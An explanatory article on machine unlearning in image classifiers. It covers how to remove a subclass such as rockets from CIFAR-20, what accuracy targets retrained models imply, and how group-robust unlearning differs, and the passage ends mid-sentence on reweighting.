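# Subclass unlearning in image classifiers and how it differs from group-robust unlearning

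## Classes, subclasses and what it means to unlearn

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. In image classifiers, subclass unlearning does this for every image of one kind, such as rockets, within a broader label that the classifier goes on using, such as "vehicles". Afterwards, the classifier should behave as if its training data had never included a rocket. A related task, group-robust unlearning, also removes the influence of chosen training images but tries to keep the model's accuracy on the group they came from.

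An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. It calculates these probabilities using a large number of adjustable values called weights. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) uses two networks that are common in this field: ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), with about 85 million. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled images, the training set, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that each image's label becomes more probable. The finished weights contain no record of which image changed which weight, and deleting an image file from the disk does not change the trained model.

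### The CIFAR-20 set-up

Most experiments on subclass unlearning use CIFAR-100, a small dataset that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled. It holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images, form 20 superclasses of five (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Every image has a "fine" label for its class, such as rocket, and a "coarse" label for its superclass, such as vehicles 2.

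To study subclasses, researchers train a classifier on the coarse labels alone, a setup usually called CIFAR-20. It has 20 outputs and 50,000 training images, 2,500 per superclass. The superclass "vehicles 2" contains lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. The classifier has no output for "rocket", so the correct output for a rocket is "vehicles 2", the same as for a tractor. The experimenter uses the fine labels only after training, to identify the 500 images to delete.

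Subclass labels are not always available. *NOVO* (2025), which uses the same set-up, notes that some methods implicitly assume the subclass label is known, at least for the images to forget. A company whose images are labelled only "vehicle" would have to identify the ones showing rockets before it could use such a method to forget them.

Some superclasses have more similar members than others. The five subclasses of "people" are babies, boys, girls, men and women, who closely resemble one another, while a rocket and a lawn mower share a superclass but have little in common. Krizhevsky admits that some of the groupings are loose, such as mushrooms under "fruit and vegetables". The difficulty of deleting one subclass in five therefore varies considerably between superclasses.

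### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

Write the training set as $D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$, where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its superclass label and $N$ is 50,000. The forget set $D_f$ contains the images whose influence has to go. For the rocket request, with $s_i$ standing for the fine label,

$$D_f=\{(x_i,y_i): s_i=\text{rocket}\}.$$

The retain set, $D_r=D\setminus D_f$, is everything else, here 49,500 images. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits it in two. The adjacent retain set holds the images most closely related to the forget set, here the 2,000 images of the four sibling subclasses, and the remote retain set holds the other 47,500. The paper makes this split because an average over the whole retain set can hide damage to the siblings. Siblings make up about 4% of the retain set, so a fall of 25 percentage points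 in their accuracy would lower the overall average by only about one point.

Now let $A$ be the training algorithm and $\theta$ the weights it produces. The original model has weights $\theta_o=A(D)$. The retrained model has weights $\theta_r=A(D_r)$: the same algorithm, started afresh, with no rockets in the data. Many papers call it the gold model. Exact unlearning means discarding $\theta_o$ and using $\theta_r$ in its place. Approximate unlearning keeps the old weights and alters them,

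$$\theta_u=U(\theta_o,D_f,D_r),$$

where the procedure $U$ should, in the formulation of De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, bring the model as close as possible to the retrained one.

Approximate unlearning is useful when retraining takes too long. Retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-20 without rockets took Foster and colleagues about seven and a half minutes. Retraining on ImageNet, a far larger collection, without one class took Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024) about 26 hours in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*. When a model retrains in minutes, retraining is the better choice. CIFAR-20 is useful in research because retraining on it is fast enough that an approximate method can be compared with the retrained model. Approximation gives up certainty, however. Foster and colleagues concede that their method comes with no mathematical guarantee that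 it has unlearned a given image, and they say the same of every method they compared it with.

"As close as possible" needs some care, because training is partly random. It starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs of $A(D_r)$ give two different sets of weights, neither more correct than the other. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, therefore compare probability distributions over weights. Let $w$ be the trained weights, $S$ the alteration that should remove the forget set's influence, and $S_0$ some function chosen without any use of $D_f$. Forgetting is complete when

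$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\;\|\;P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)=0.$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Zero divergence here means that altered weights that came from all the data are statistically indistinguishable from weights that came from the retain set alone. Even an attacker with the weights could then do no better than chance at guessing whether the rockets had been in the training data. $S_0$ may not use $D_f$, because otherwise it could retrain on all the data, including the rockets, and the original model would pass unchanged.

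A ruined model also satisfies the equation. Setting every weight to the same constant removes all trace of the rockets, and of everything else. Golatkar and colleagues accordingly minimise a sum,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{D_r}(S(w))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\;\|\;P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big),$$

in which $L_{D_r}$ is the altered model's error on the retain set and $\lambda$ sets how much of that error the owner will accept in exchange for more complete forgetting.

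Estimating these distributions directly is impractical for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead use quantities computed from the model, such as its accuracy on the forget set, its confidence or the time it takes to relearn the deleted images. Golatkar and colleagues call these quantities readout functions and prove that if the weight distributions match, every readout matches too. The converse does not hold, so a model can match the retrained one on two or three readouts while its weights still hold information about the rockets.

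### Three kinds of request

Foster and colleagues test their method on three tasks, which differ only in how they choose $D_f$.

| Request | Example | Left in the training data | Old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 100 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100 | Thousands of images of the same kinds | In use |
| Whole class | All 2,500 images of "vehicles 2" | No image with that label | Out of use |
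| Subclass | All 500 images of rockets | No rockets, but 2,000 images of siblings | In use |

After a random deletion, the retrained model has still learned from many images like the deleted ones, so it classifies them much as it would any new image. After a whole-class deletion, no remaining image carries the label, so training never raises that label's probability. Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning* that the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted images then tends to zero. Some similar images remain, such as the pickup trucks and trains in "vehicles 1", but they carry a different label and can only make the model more likely to give the deleted images that label.

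Only a subclass request removes every image of one kind while keeping its label in use for closely related images. The classifier still learns the label "vehicles 2" from lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, and the remaining data contain no rockets under any other label. Whether the retrained model labels a rocket "vehicles 2" depends on how much rockets have in common with those other subclasses. In practice, it places few rockets in their old superclass but most babies in theirs. Approximate methods face a further difficulty because the weights used to recognise rockets may also be used to recognise tanks.

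Di and colleagues remove the deleted class from the test set after a whole-class request, but leave it unchanged after a subclass request because "vehicles 2" is still a possible answer.

The terminology is inconsistent and can mislead. Di and colleagues call the subclass request "group forgetting" and treat it as a special case of random forgetting, but it has little to do with group-robust unlearning, where a group is the set of images that share both a label and an attribute, such as blond hair and male. "A subset of a class" can mean one kind of image within the class, such as rockets, or any set of images with the same label. Foster and colleagues' formal definition of subclass forgetting covers any such set, and Niu and colleagues delete 100 randomly chosen images of a class. Such a deletion resembles random forgetting because it leaves images of the same kind behind, so the results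 provide little evidence about removing rockets.

### Reasons for deleting a subclass

The most common reason for unlearning in the literature is legal. European and Californian privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, add that people may withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time. On their reading, the company must then deal with both the data and the models derived from it. Niu and colleagues give the example of a user who discovers that a facial recognition firm has trained on their pictures. Cheng and colleagues describe an employee who resigns and whose face should be removed from the model that controls the doors.

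Whether deleting a person counts as a subclass request depends on the classifier's labels. It is a whole-class request if each person has their own label. If the labels are broader, the person's pictures share a class with many other people's, and may be split across two classes. Di and colleagues, for example, train a classifier to tell whether a face is smiling and then delete 82 people, whose pictures include both smiling and unsmiling ones.

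Other requests concern the content of the data. Foster and colleagues mention harmful, manipulated and outdated information, and Cheng and colleagues mention social biases and offensive material. Data can also be faulty because annotators mislabelled them or an attacker planted them to corrupt the model (poisoned data). A subclass is a natural unit for such requests. An owner who decided that mushrooms should never have gone under "fruit and vegetables" would want all 500 mushroom images removed and the apples and pears left alone. The owner would presumably also want the model to stop giving mushrooms that label, which retraining without those images does not guarantee. The reason for a request therefore affects what counts as success.

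### How the rocket task became standard

Machine unlearning dates from 2015, when Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed methods that do not carry over to deep networks. Golatkar and colleagues extended unlearning to deep networks in 2019, in a paper presented in 2020. They considered removing either a whole class or some of its images while the model keeps its knowledge of that class. Their image experiments, on CIFAR-10 and on the faces of ten celebrities, removed either a full class or a hundred images that belonged to one class but did not make up a named subclass.

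A toy experiment in the same paper comes closer. One class consisted of two clusters of points, and the task was to forget one cluster, which makes this a small example of subclass unlearning. The model was a logistic regression, small enough to train 100 times from different random starts, so Golatkar and colleagues could estimate both distributions in their definition. After unlearning, the two distributions overlapped almost perfectly, which shows that a simple model can meet the strict definition. For their deep networks, they could give only an upper bound on the information that remained.

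Chundawat and colleagues supplied the missing benchmark by merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into its 20 superclasses and removing one subclass at a time: rockets, mushrooms, babies, lamps or sea. They chose this setup because it is harder than ordinary deletion, since the model must forget one kind of image without getting worse at recognizing others that look similar. They also tested a series of requests, as a working system might receive them, to remove rockets, then mushrooms, then lamps. Foster and colleagues used the same classes and gave "rocket out of vehicles" as their example of a subclass task.

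Later papers kept this arrangement. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports CIFAR-20 results for several subclasses with ResNet-18, and Cheng and colleagues use CIFAR-20 as their example of a forget set entangled with its neighbours. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) scores the siblings separately from the rest of the retained images. It also defines its forget and retain sets on test images, while most other papers use training images, so readers comparing accuracies have to check which images each paper uses. Outside CIFAR, *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and removes marmosets from "monkey", so that searches for "marmoset" or "monkey" no longer return marmosets.

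A shared test makes methods comparable, but this one is narrow. It uses tiny images, equal-sized subclasses and fine labels that come with the data, and real collections rarely have all three.

### The stages of the job

Whoever carries out a subclass deletion has five things to do, and the order matters, because each choice limits the next.

1. Set the target. Decide what the model should do with rocket images afterwards, and whether the accuracy on any group has to survive the deletion.
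2. Assemble the forget set, and mark the sibling images within the retain set.
3. Change the weights, by retraining, by further training of the existing model or by shrinking the weights that matter most to the subclass.
4. Protect the siblings, during the change or in a repair step after it.
5. Check the result on rockets, on siblings and on everything else, with training and test images kept apart. A membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data, adds a test that accuracy cannot supply.

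## What the model should do with the removed subclass

The first decision is how many rockets the altered classifier should still label "vehicles 2". The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on rockets. Such a model still has to give every rocket one of its 20 labels, and some of those will be "vehicles 2", so the target should not be zero. How often this happens depends heavily on the subclass, and for some subclasses the right forget accuracy is close to the original model's.

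### What retrained models do

Foster and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, leaving out one of five subclasses each time. Without rockets in the training data, accuracy on rockets fell from 79.3% to 10.7% for ResNet-18 and from 94.5% to 22.3% for the Vision Transformer. Without sea, accuracy on sea images fell much less, from 96.3% to 91.5% for ResNet-18 and from 99.2% to 95.1% for the Vision Transformer. *NOVO*, which reuses these figures, describes them as accuracies on test images.

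The table gives the accuracy on the removed subclass, in percent, for all five. The ± figures show the spread between training runs.

| Removed subclass | Superclass | ResNet-18, original | ResNet-18, retrained | ViT, original | ViT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Fruit and vegetables | 72.2 | 10.5 ± 2.0 | 97.1 | 26.6 ± 6.4 |
| Rockets | Vehicles 2 | 79.3 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 94.5 | 22.3 ± 8.3 |
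| Lamps | Electrical devices | 72.7 | 23.0 ± 4.7 | 89.6 | 34.6 ± 8.6 |
| Babies | People | 87.0 | 80.0 ± 3.4 | 96.4 | 93.2 ± 1.1 |
| Sea | Natural scenes | 96.3 | 91.5 ± 1.9 | 99.2 | 95.1 ± 0.8 |

None of the five retrained figures is zero, and no single number would serve as a target for all of them. Removing a whole class or a random set of images gives more predictable results, and accuracy on a removed subclass can fall almost anywhere between the two. When Foster and colleagues removed the whole "vehicles 2" class, the retrained ResNet-18 gave none of that class's images the old label. When they removed 100 random images from CIFAR-10, the retrained model still classified 94.1% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for the original model.

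The correct accuracy on the removed images can even be 100%. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a ResNet-18 retrained without a random 1% of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.85% of the removed images. A ResNet-18 retrained without a different 1%, chosen to be as hard as possible to unlearn, classified all the removed images correctly. An unlearning method that lowered accuracy on those images would therefore have moved the model away from the retrained one.

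### Why rockets and sea differ

The classifier calculates a score $z_k(x)$ for each superclass $k$ and turns the 20 scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{20}e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The model labels a rocket "vehicles 2" only if the "vehicles 2" score is higher than the other 19 scores. Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k-1$ for the correct label and $p_k$ for every other label. A training step on a rocket therefore raises the "vehicles 2" score and lowers the other 19.

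Taking the 500 rockets out of the training data removes both effects. The score for "vehicles 2" on a rocket now depends on what the model learned from the siblings, and no training image has taught the model that something rocket-shaped does not belong under the other labels. The outcome therefore depends on the siblings and on how much the removed subclass looks like images in another superclass.

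Foster and colleagues and *NOVO* both attribute the remaining accuracy to similar siblings. The role of competing superclasses is an inference, though it fits the five results. The published tables give the share of removed images that keep their old label, but not the labels that the others receive. The siblings of rockets are ground vehicles, mostly wider than they are tall. A rocket is tall and narrow and often stands against the sky, like a skyscraper, which CIFAR-100 puts under "large man-made outdoor things". A model that has never trained on rockets therefore has little basis for choosing "vehicles 2" and a fairly good basis for choosing the superclass with the skyscrapers.

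Sea shares its superclass with clouds, forests, mountains and plains. These are all wide views without a central object, and photographs of plains and the sea have a similar layout, with a flat band below and sky above. If the model puts a sea image in another superclass, it will most likely choose one that contains whales or fish, since those photographs often include water, but they also have an animal in the middle. The other four subclasses in the superclass that contains babies are also human, and no other superclass contains people. The model may classify some lamp images as furniture and some mushroom images as flowers.

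Anyone with a retrained model can test the explanation about skyscrapers by listing the labels the model gives to the removed rocket images. If those labels are spread evenly over the other 19 superclasses, the explanation is wrong.

Very low accuracy does not indicate more complete unlearning, either. Random guessing among 20 labels would give 5% accuracy, but in the experiments of Chundawat and colleagues, a retrained ResNet-18 labelled only 3% of rockets "vehicles 2", presumably because they looked more like images in other superclasses.

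### Two rival targets

Much of the literature takes the retrained model as the target. Writing $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ for forget accuracy, this requires

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f(\theta_u)\approx \mathrm{Acc}_f(\theta_r).$$

Golatkar and colleagues concluded in 2019 that forgetting part of a class cannot mean misclassifying every removed image. When they removed 100 training images of one class and retrained, the model misclassified 15.3% of the removed images in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10. When they removed a whole class, it misclassified all of the removed images.

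Niu and colleagues also want the unlearned model to misclassify the same images that the retrained model would. They call a removed image "easy" if the retrained model would classify it correctly and "hard" if it would not, and they lower accuracy only on the hard ones. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ on individual images, since each might label 11 of 100 test rockets "vehicles 2" with no overlap between the two sets of 11.

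The alternative target is the lowest forget accuracy the method can reach. Cheng and colleagues describe both targets and say they adopt this one. Their method begins by raising the loss on the forget set as far as it can while holding the loss on the remote retain set constant, so the forget loss can rise past the retrained model's level.

They also prove an upper limit on forget accuracy after a later stage that repairs the siblings. The proof assumes that every forgotten image enters the repair with a loss above $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of superclasses. With 20 superclasses, $\log n$ is about 3.0, and a higher loss means that the old label has a probability below one in twenty. Some other label must then be more probable, so the model cannot choose the old one. The proof sets no lower limit on forget accuracy, which is what one would expect if lower is always better.

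Their main comparisons include the original model but not one retrained without the removed subclass. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, they remove aquarium fish from the "fish" class and bring accuracy on the removed training images to 0%. A retrained model might well still label many aquarium fish as fish, because the remaining subclasses are all fish, so the reader cannot tell how far 0% is below a retrained model's accuracy.

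The choice of target can reverse a ranking. *NOVO* counts lower forget accuracy as better, although the retrained reference averages 54.3% over the five subclasses. Its own score of 14.4% therefore beats the 43.5% of Foster and colleagues' method, which is much closer to the reference. (*NOVO* also changes the network's architecture, so its own retrained reference might differ somewhat.)

### Which purpose suits which target

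Cheng and colleagues say that what the model should do depends on the reason for the request. For privacy, they want it to imitate a model retrained on the retain set. For undesirable material, such as social biases or offensive content, they want its performance on the forget set to be as low as possible. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues similarly hold that removing biases, resolving the confusion caused by mislabelled data, and protecting user privacy each need their own definition of forgetting.

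This division seems right. A person who withdraws their data has a claim about what the model learned from it, and a model retrained without that data has learned nothing from it. An owner who finds that the classifier behaves harmfully wants the behaviour to stop, whatever caused it.

Matching the retrained model can fail badly for an owner who needs a particular output to disappear. A model retrained without sea images still labels more than 90% of them "natural scenes", because training on the sibling subclasses is enough to produce that label. The effect is weaker for mushrooms, but roughly a tenth to a quarter would still be labelled "fruit and vegetables". Such an owner should state the change in output as a separate requirement rather than expect deletion to achieve it.

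Aiming for the lowest possible accuracy also does not specify what the model should predict instead. This does not matter when there are only two labels. In one experiment on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless sentences, Cheng and colleagues first mislabel toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. A sentence that then loses its wrong label automatically gets the right one. With 20 superclasses, a mushroom that loses "fruit and vegetables" could end up under "flowers" or "large carnivores", and both count as equally good. If the owner knows the correct label, high accuracy on that label is a better target than low accuracy on the old one.

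Low accuracy on the forgotten subclass does not ensure privacy, because a model can reach zero accuracy without losing anything it learned from the images. The method in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* leaves the original weights $\theta_o$ unchanged. It adds a small change to the input image when the classifier runs, designed to make the model fail only on the forgotten subclass. This can fully meet a low-accuracy target, but anyone who obtains the weights and leaves out the added change has the original model.

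Pushing sea accuracy from 91% to zero also harms the siblings, because it means separating sea from plains and clouds when the retrained model groups all three together. The further a method pushes accuracy below the retrained model's, the more it has to interfere with features that the siblings need. For a group-robust request, the target would instead be the original model's accuracy on the affected group.

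### The Streisand effect

A model that is too obviously wrong about the forgotten images may also reveal that someone deleted them. Researchers call this the Streisand effect. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) traces the name to the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have an aerial photograph of her Malibu house removed from an environmental activist's website. She lost, and the press coverage sent more than a million visitors to the site.

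Chundawat and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument for unlearning. In their example, the owner of a classifier with an "aeroplanes" class wants to remove Boeing aircraft from it. The other aircraft stay in the training data, so a model trained without any Boeing images would still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes. If the unlearned model instead labels every Boeing a mushroom or an animal, but labels other unfamiliar aircraft correctly, it must be distinguishing Boeings from other aircraft with information that came from the Boeing images. In their view, such a model still contains that information and uses it to misclassify Boeings.

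An outsider could detect this without access to the weights by submitting new photographs of Boeings and other aircraft and comparing the error rates. The comparison would reveal that the owner removed Boeings, but not whether a particular photograph was in the training data, which is what membership inference attacks test.

A model can also give itself away by being too unsure. Golatkar and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's output,

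$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads it evenly. The original model was very confident on the forget set, and the retrained one less so. They then tried a common shortcut, which is to give the forgotten images random labels and continue training. The entropy on those images bunched up around the value for pure guessing, unlike that of any model that had simply never seen them. Golatkar and colleagues warn that this treatment may reveal more about the deleted images than the original model did.

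The same objection applies to some extent to Chundawat and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to imitate a network with random weights on the forget set. They propose a score that is close to 1 when the model's outputs on the forget set resemble such a network's, but they say the ideal is the retrained model's score, not 1. For the sea subclass, their retrained ResNet-18 scores 0.87 and their unlearned one scores 0.98.

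How much the effect matters depends on the subclass. Chundawat and colleagues' retrained ResNet-18 labels only three of 100 test rockets "vehicles 2", so a classifier that labels none of them that way is hardly suspicious. But every retrained model in either paper labels more than 80 of 100 sea images "natural scenes". Anyone who noticed that a classifier recognised plains and clouds but never the sea would guess that it had been made to unlearn the sea.

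What the model should do also depends on why the subclass was removed. A company that announces that it has removed offensive material loses nothing if outsiders can confirm the removal. A firm that deletes a former employee's face from its door system may have more reason to conceal the removal. A conspicuous failure on the subclass is evidence that the model retains information about it, but the absence of such a failure does not show that the information is gone.

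Di and colleagues check for the effect by comparing confusion matrices, which tabulate true labels against predicted ones, for the forgotten images and for the test set. After deleting random CIFAR-10 images, they found nothing that would reveal the deletion. The check makes sense there because a retrained model treats randomly removed images like any new ones. It would mislead after a rocket deletion. A retrained model is far worse on rockets than on the rest of the test set, so the two matrices should differ. The useful comparison is between the unlearned model's confusion matrix for the rockets and a retrained model's for the same images.

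### Estimating the target without retraining

An owner who cannot afford to retrain the model needs a substitute for the retrained model's figures. Several exist, and some suit a subclass better than others.

Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the test set as a reference. The model has not learned from those images, so its behaviour on them should indicate how it would behave on images it had properly forgotten. They propose this for their randomness score, but the same reasoning extends to accuracy. This approach works reasonably well for random deletions. Niu and colleagues delete 100 random images of a class from CIFAR-10, and their retrained ResNet-18 scores 86.9% on the deleted images and 85.3% on the test set.

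Test accuracy is an unreliable guide to how accurate a model should be on a whole subclass after unlearning it. The retrained ResNet-18 of Foster and colleagues scores about 82% on test images of the retained subclasses. That figure is nearly right as an estimate of its accuracy on babies when they are the removed subclass, but it is ten points too low for sea and about 70 points too high for rockets. The original model's accuracy on test images of rockets is not a good estimate either, because that model was trained on other rockets and classifies 79% of the test images correctly.

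Niu and colleagues offer a more elaborate substitute, which predicts the retrained model's answer for each forgotten image. They begin with a second unlearning problem to which they already know the answer:

1. Train the original model further on a held-out set of images, which produces a "twin" model.
2. Treat the held-out images as the ones that the twin should forget. The model that never trained on them is the original, which is already to hand.
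3. Run the original model on the held-out images and mark each one as easy or hard, according to whether the model classifies it correctly.
4. Train a small classifier to predict these marks, then apply it to the real forget set.

The small classifier uses three measurements of each image: its distance from the most similar retained images, how much the model's output changes under a small adversarial perturbation (an alteration chosen to make the model err), and its loss in a fresh network trained for one or two passes through part of the data. The share of forgotten images it classifies as easy is an estimate of the right forget accuracy.

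The method assumes that the held-out images and the forget set come from the same distribution. This is true for the random parts of a class on which Niu and colleagues tested the method, but not for rockets. In the twin problem, the original model has trained on many images of the same kinds as the held-out ones, whereas a model retrained without rockets has trained on no rockets, so the small classifier would probably predict too many easy images. The distance measurement might still work for rockets if it does not rely on the original model's internal features. That model learned to give rockets and tractors the same label, and may represent them as more alike than a retrained model would.

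Training a more modest network without rockets takes less compute than full retraining and is probably a safer substitute. Any such network shows how much can be learned about rockets from the sibling subclasses alone. Chundawat and colleagues train a model for a single pass through half of the retained data. They use it to guide unlearning rather than to set a target, and report that the procedure runs about 20 times faster than retraining. The model's accuracy on rockets would give a first estimate of the target, though probably too low a one if the model still recognises the siblings poorly.

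Foster and colleagues' results suggest that a small network can only roughly predict how a larger one will perform on a removed subclass after retraining. Retraining the Vision Transformer took them about 36 minutes, nearly five times as long as retraining the ResNet-18. Both models score low on mushrooms, rockets and lamps and high on babies and sea, but the ResNet-18's figures are 4 to 16 points lower in every case. An owner who could retrain only the ResNet-18 would know that sea should stay above 90% and that rockets should fall a long way, but not whether rockets should end at 10% or 25%.

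### How far the reference varies

Training is partly random, so even full retraining produces a range of target accuracies. Retrained models differ most on subclasses whose siblings help little in classifying them. Foster and colleagues' retrained Vision Transformers vary by 8.3 points around their average on rockets, so scores from 14% to 31% are ordinary, but they vary by only 0.8 points on sea. An unlearned Vision Transformer that scores 30% on rockets is therefore consistent with retraining, while one that scores 85% on sea is not, even though both scores are within about ten points of the average for their subclass.

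The training procedure matters more than chance does. Chundawat and colleagues retrained the same two types of network without the same five subclasses, but started from pretrained weights and trained for only five passes through the data. Foster and colleagues used a different schedule and stopped when progress ended. The results on the removed subclass, in percent, are some way apart:

| Removed subclass | ResNet-18, Chundawat and colleagues | ResNet-18, Foster and colleagues | ViT, Chundawat and colleagues | ViT, Foster and colleagues |
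|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 4 | 10.5 | 4 | 26.6 |
| Rockets | 3 | 10.7 | 9 | 22.3 |
| Lamps | 14 | 23.0 | 13 | 34.6 |
| Babies | 82 | 80.0 | 92 | 93.2 |
| Sea | 83 | 91.5 | 85 | 95.1 |

For mushrooms in the Vision Transformer, the gap is more than 22 points, over three times the spread between Foster and colleagues' own runs. Both figures are correct, because the retrained model is $A(D_r)$ and a different training algorithm $A$ gives a different reference. The reference therefore has to come from the same network and training procedure as the model to be altered, not from a published table.

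If the network was pretrained on images that included rockets, retraining on the retain set starts from those pretrained weights and keeps whatever they encode about rockets. The comparison between the unlearned and retrained models is still fair, since both share that starting point. But the retrained model has still been trained on rockets, and an owner with a legal duty to remove certain images would have to check the pretraining data as well.

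An owner with enough compute should retrain several times and, for each subclass separately, accept any forget accuracy within the range of the results. The 54.3% average in *NOVO* includes subclasses at 22% and 95%, so a method could match the average exactly and still be wrong on all five subclasses.

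## What group-robust unlearning asks for instead

A subclass request removes every image of one kind, and lower accuracy on that kind is often the expected result. Requests from people usually cover only part of a group. For example, some of the blond men in a face dataset might ask a company to delete their photographs, while other blond men stay in the data or keep using the product. The classifier should lose what it learned from the men who asked without getting worse at recognising the others. De Min and colleagues named this task group-robust unlearning in 2025. They took the idea of a group from earlier research on classifiers that do well on average but badly on unusual combinations of features.

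### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa et al. (2019) define a group in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* as a pair $(y,a)$, where $y$ is the label and $a$ is an attribute that the classifier does not have to predict. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they use hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the attribute, which gives four groups. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. They also built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds. Its label is waterbird or landbird, and its attribute is a water or land background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

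A CIFAR-20 subclass belongs to a single superclass, but an attribute can occur with more than one label. Men, for example, can have blond or dark hair. If few of the men in the data are blond, a classifier can learn to treat "male" as evidence for "dark". It will then misclassify many blond men, even though it classifies most images correctly. These errors barely lower average accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy in any group. With ordinary training, their CelebA model classified 94.8% of all test images correctly but only 41.1% of those in its worst group.

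Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a group with 1% of the images has 1% of the influence. Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group-DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a number $q_g$ for each group, and these numbers always add up to one. At each step, it takes a training image, raises the $q_g$ of that image's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the $q_g$, and then changes the model's weights by an amount proportional to $q_g$. A group with a high loss gains influence and gives it up again as the model improves on it.

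Large networks can fit every training image, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups at once and focusing on the group with the highest loss has almost no effect. Group-DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group, the same as ordinary training. It worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights heavily. With the heavy penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group-DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training, while average accuracy was 93.5% for group-DRO and 95.8% for ordinary training.

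### The definition

De Min and colleagues bring these groups into unlearning. The procedure still has to remove the influence of the forget set, but for every group $g$ it must also satisfy

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta_u)\approx\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta_o),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is accuracy on test images of the group. The right-hand side contains the original model, not the retrained one. They draw the contrast with subclass unlearning in a single sentence: group-robust unlearning "focuses on preserving group accuracies", while subclass unlearning makes the model "behave as if the target subclass was never in the training set".

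Group-robust unlearning is described as a generalisation of random unlearning that does not assume the forget set is a random sample of the training data. As in random unlearning, other images of the same kind as the deleted ones normally remain in the training data.

The assumption matters because requests are not random. De Min and colleagues cite one study in which 44.4% of the requests concerning news websites related to professional wrongdoing or crime, and another in which wealthier and more educated people were more likely to ask for deletion. In the second, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), Dawen Zhang and colleagues deleted half the data of either a privileged or an unprivileged group. They attributed the differences between unlearning methods mostly to the methods themselves, not to the skewed deletion. But they used small networks for tabular data, and De Min and colleagues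 found clear damage in image classifiers. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists the effect of skewed requests on fairness as a distinct line of work. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that standard tests can understate the privacy risk to minorities because they delete randomly chosen data.

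### What deletion does to the people who remain

The unlearning ratio is the share of a group's training images that the owner deletes. De Min and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA to recognise blond hair, and it classified 40.6% of the test images of blond men correctly. When they deleted half of the blond men from the training data and retrained, that accuracy fell to 34.4%. In a separate set of runs, deleting nine in ten lowered it from 41.1% to 25.4%. Accuracy over the whole test set was 95.9% for all four models, so an owner who checked only that figure would have missed the drop for blond men.

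Large groups lose much less accuracy. In another experiment, De Min and colleagues removed up to 90% of both the smallest group, blond men, and the largest, women who are not blond. The largest group's share of the data fell from 44% to 7%, but its accuracy dropped only mildly. The share of blond men fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and their accuracy dropped by about 20 points. The network still had thousands of images of women to learn from, but fewer than 150 of blond men.

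These results show a conflict in the definition. Unlearning should bring the model close to the retrained one, which scores 34.4% on blond men, but group robustness should keep it close to the original, which scores 40.6%. De Min and colleagues avoid this conflict by changing the retraining procedure. The retrained model is $A(D_r)$, and $A$ does not have to sample the remaining images equally often.

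### Restoring the group's share by reweighting

Suppose group $g$ had $n_g$ of the $N$ original training images and $m_g$ of them remain. Its original share of the training data was $n_g/N$. To give the remaining images that same share, the training algorithm has to draw each of them with a probability $p_g$ such that

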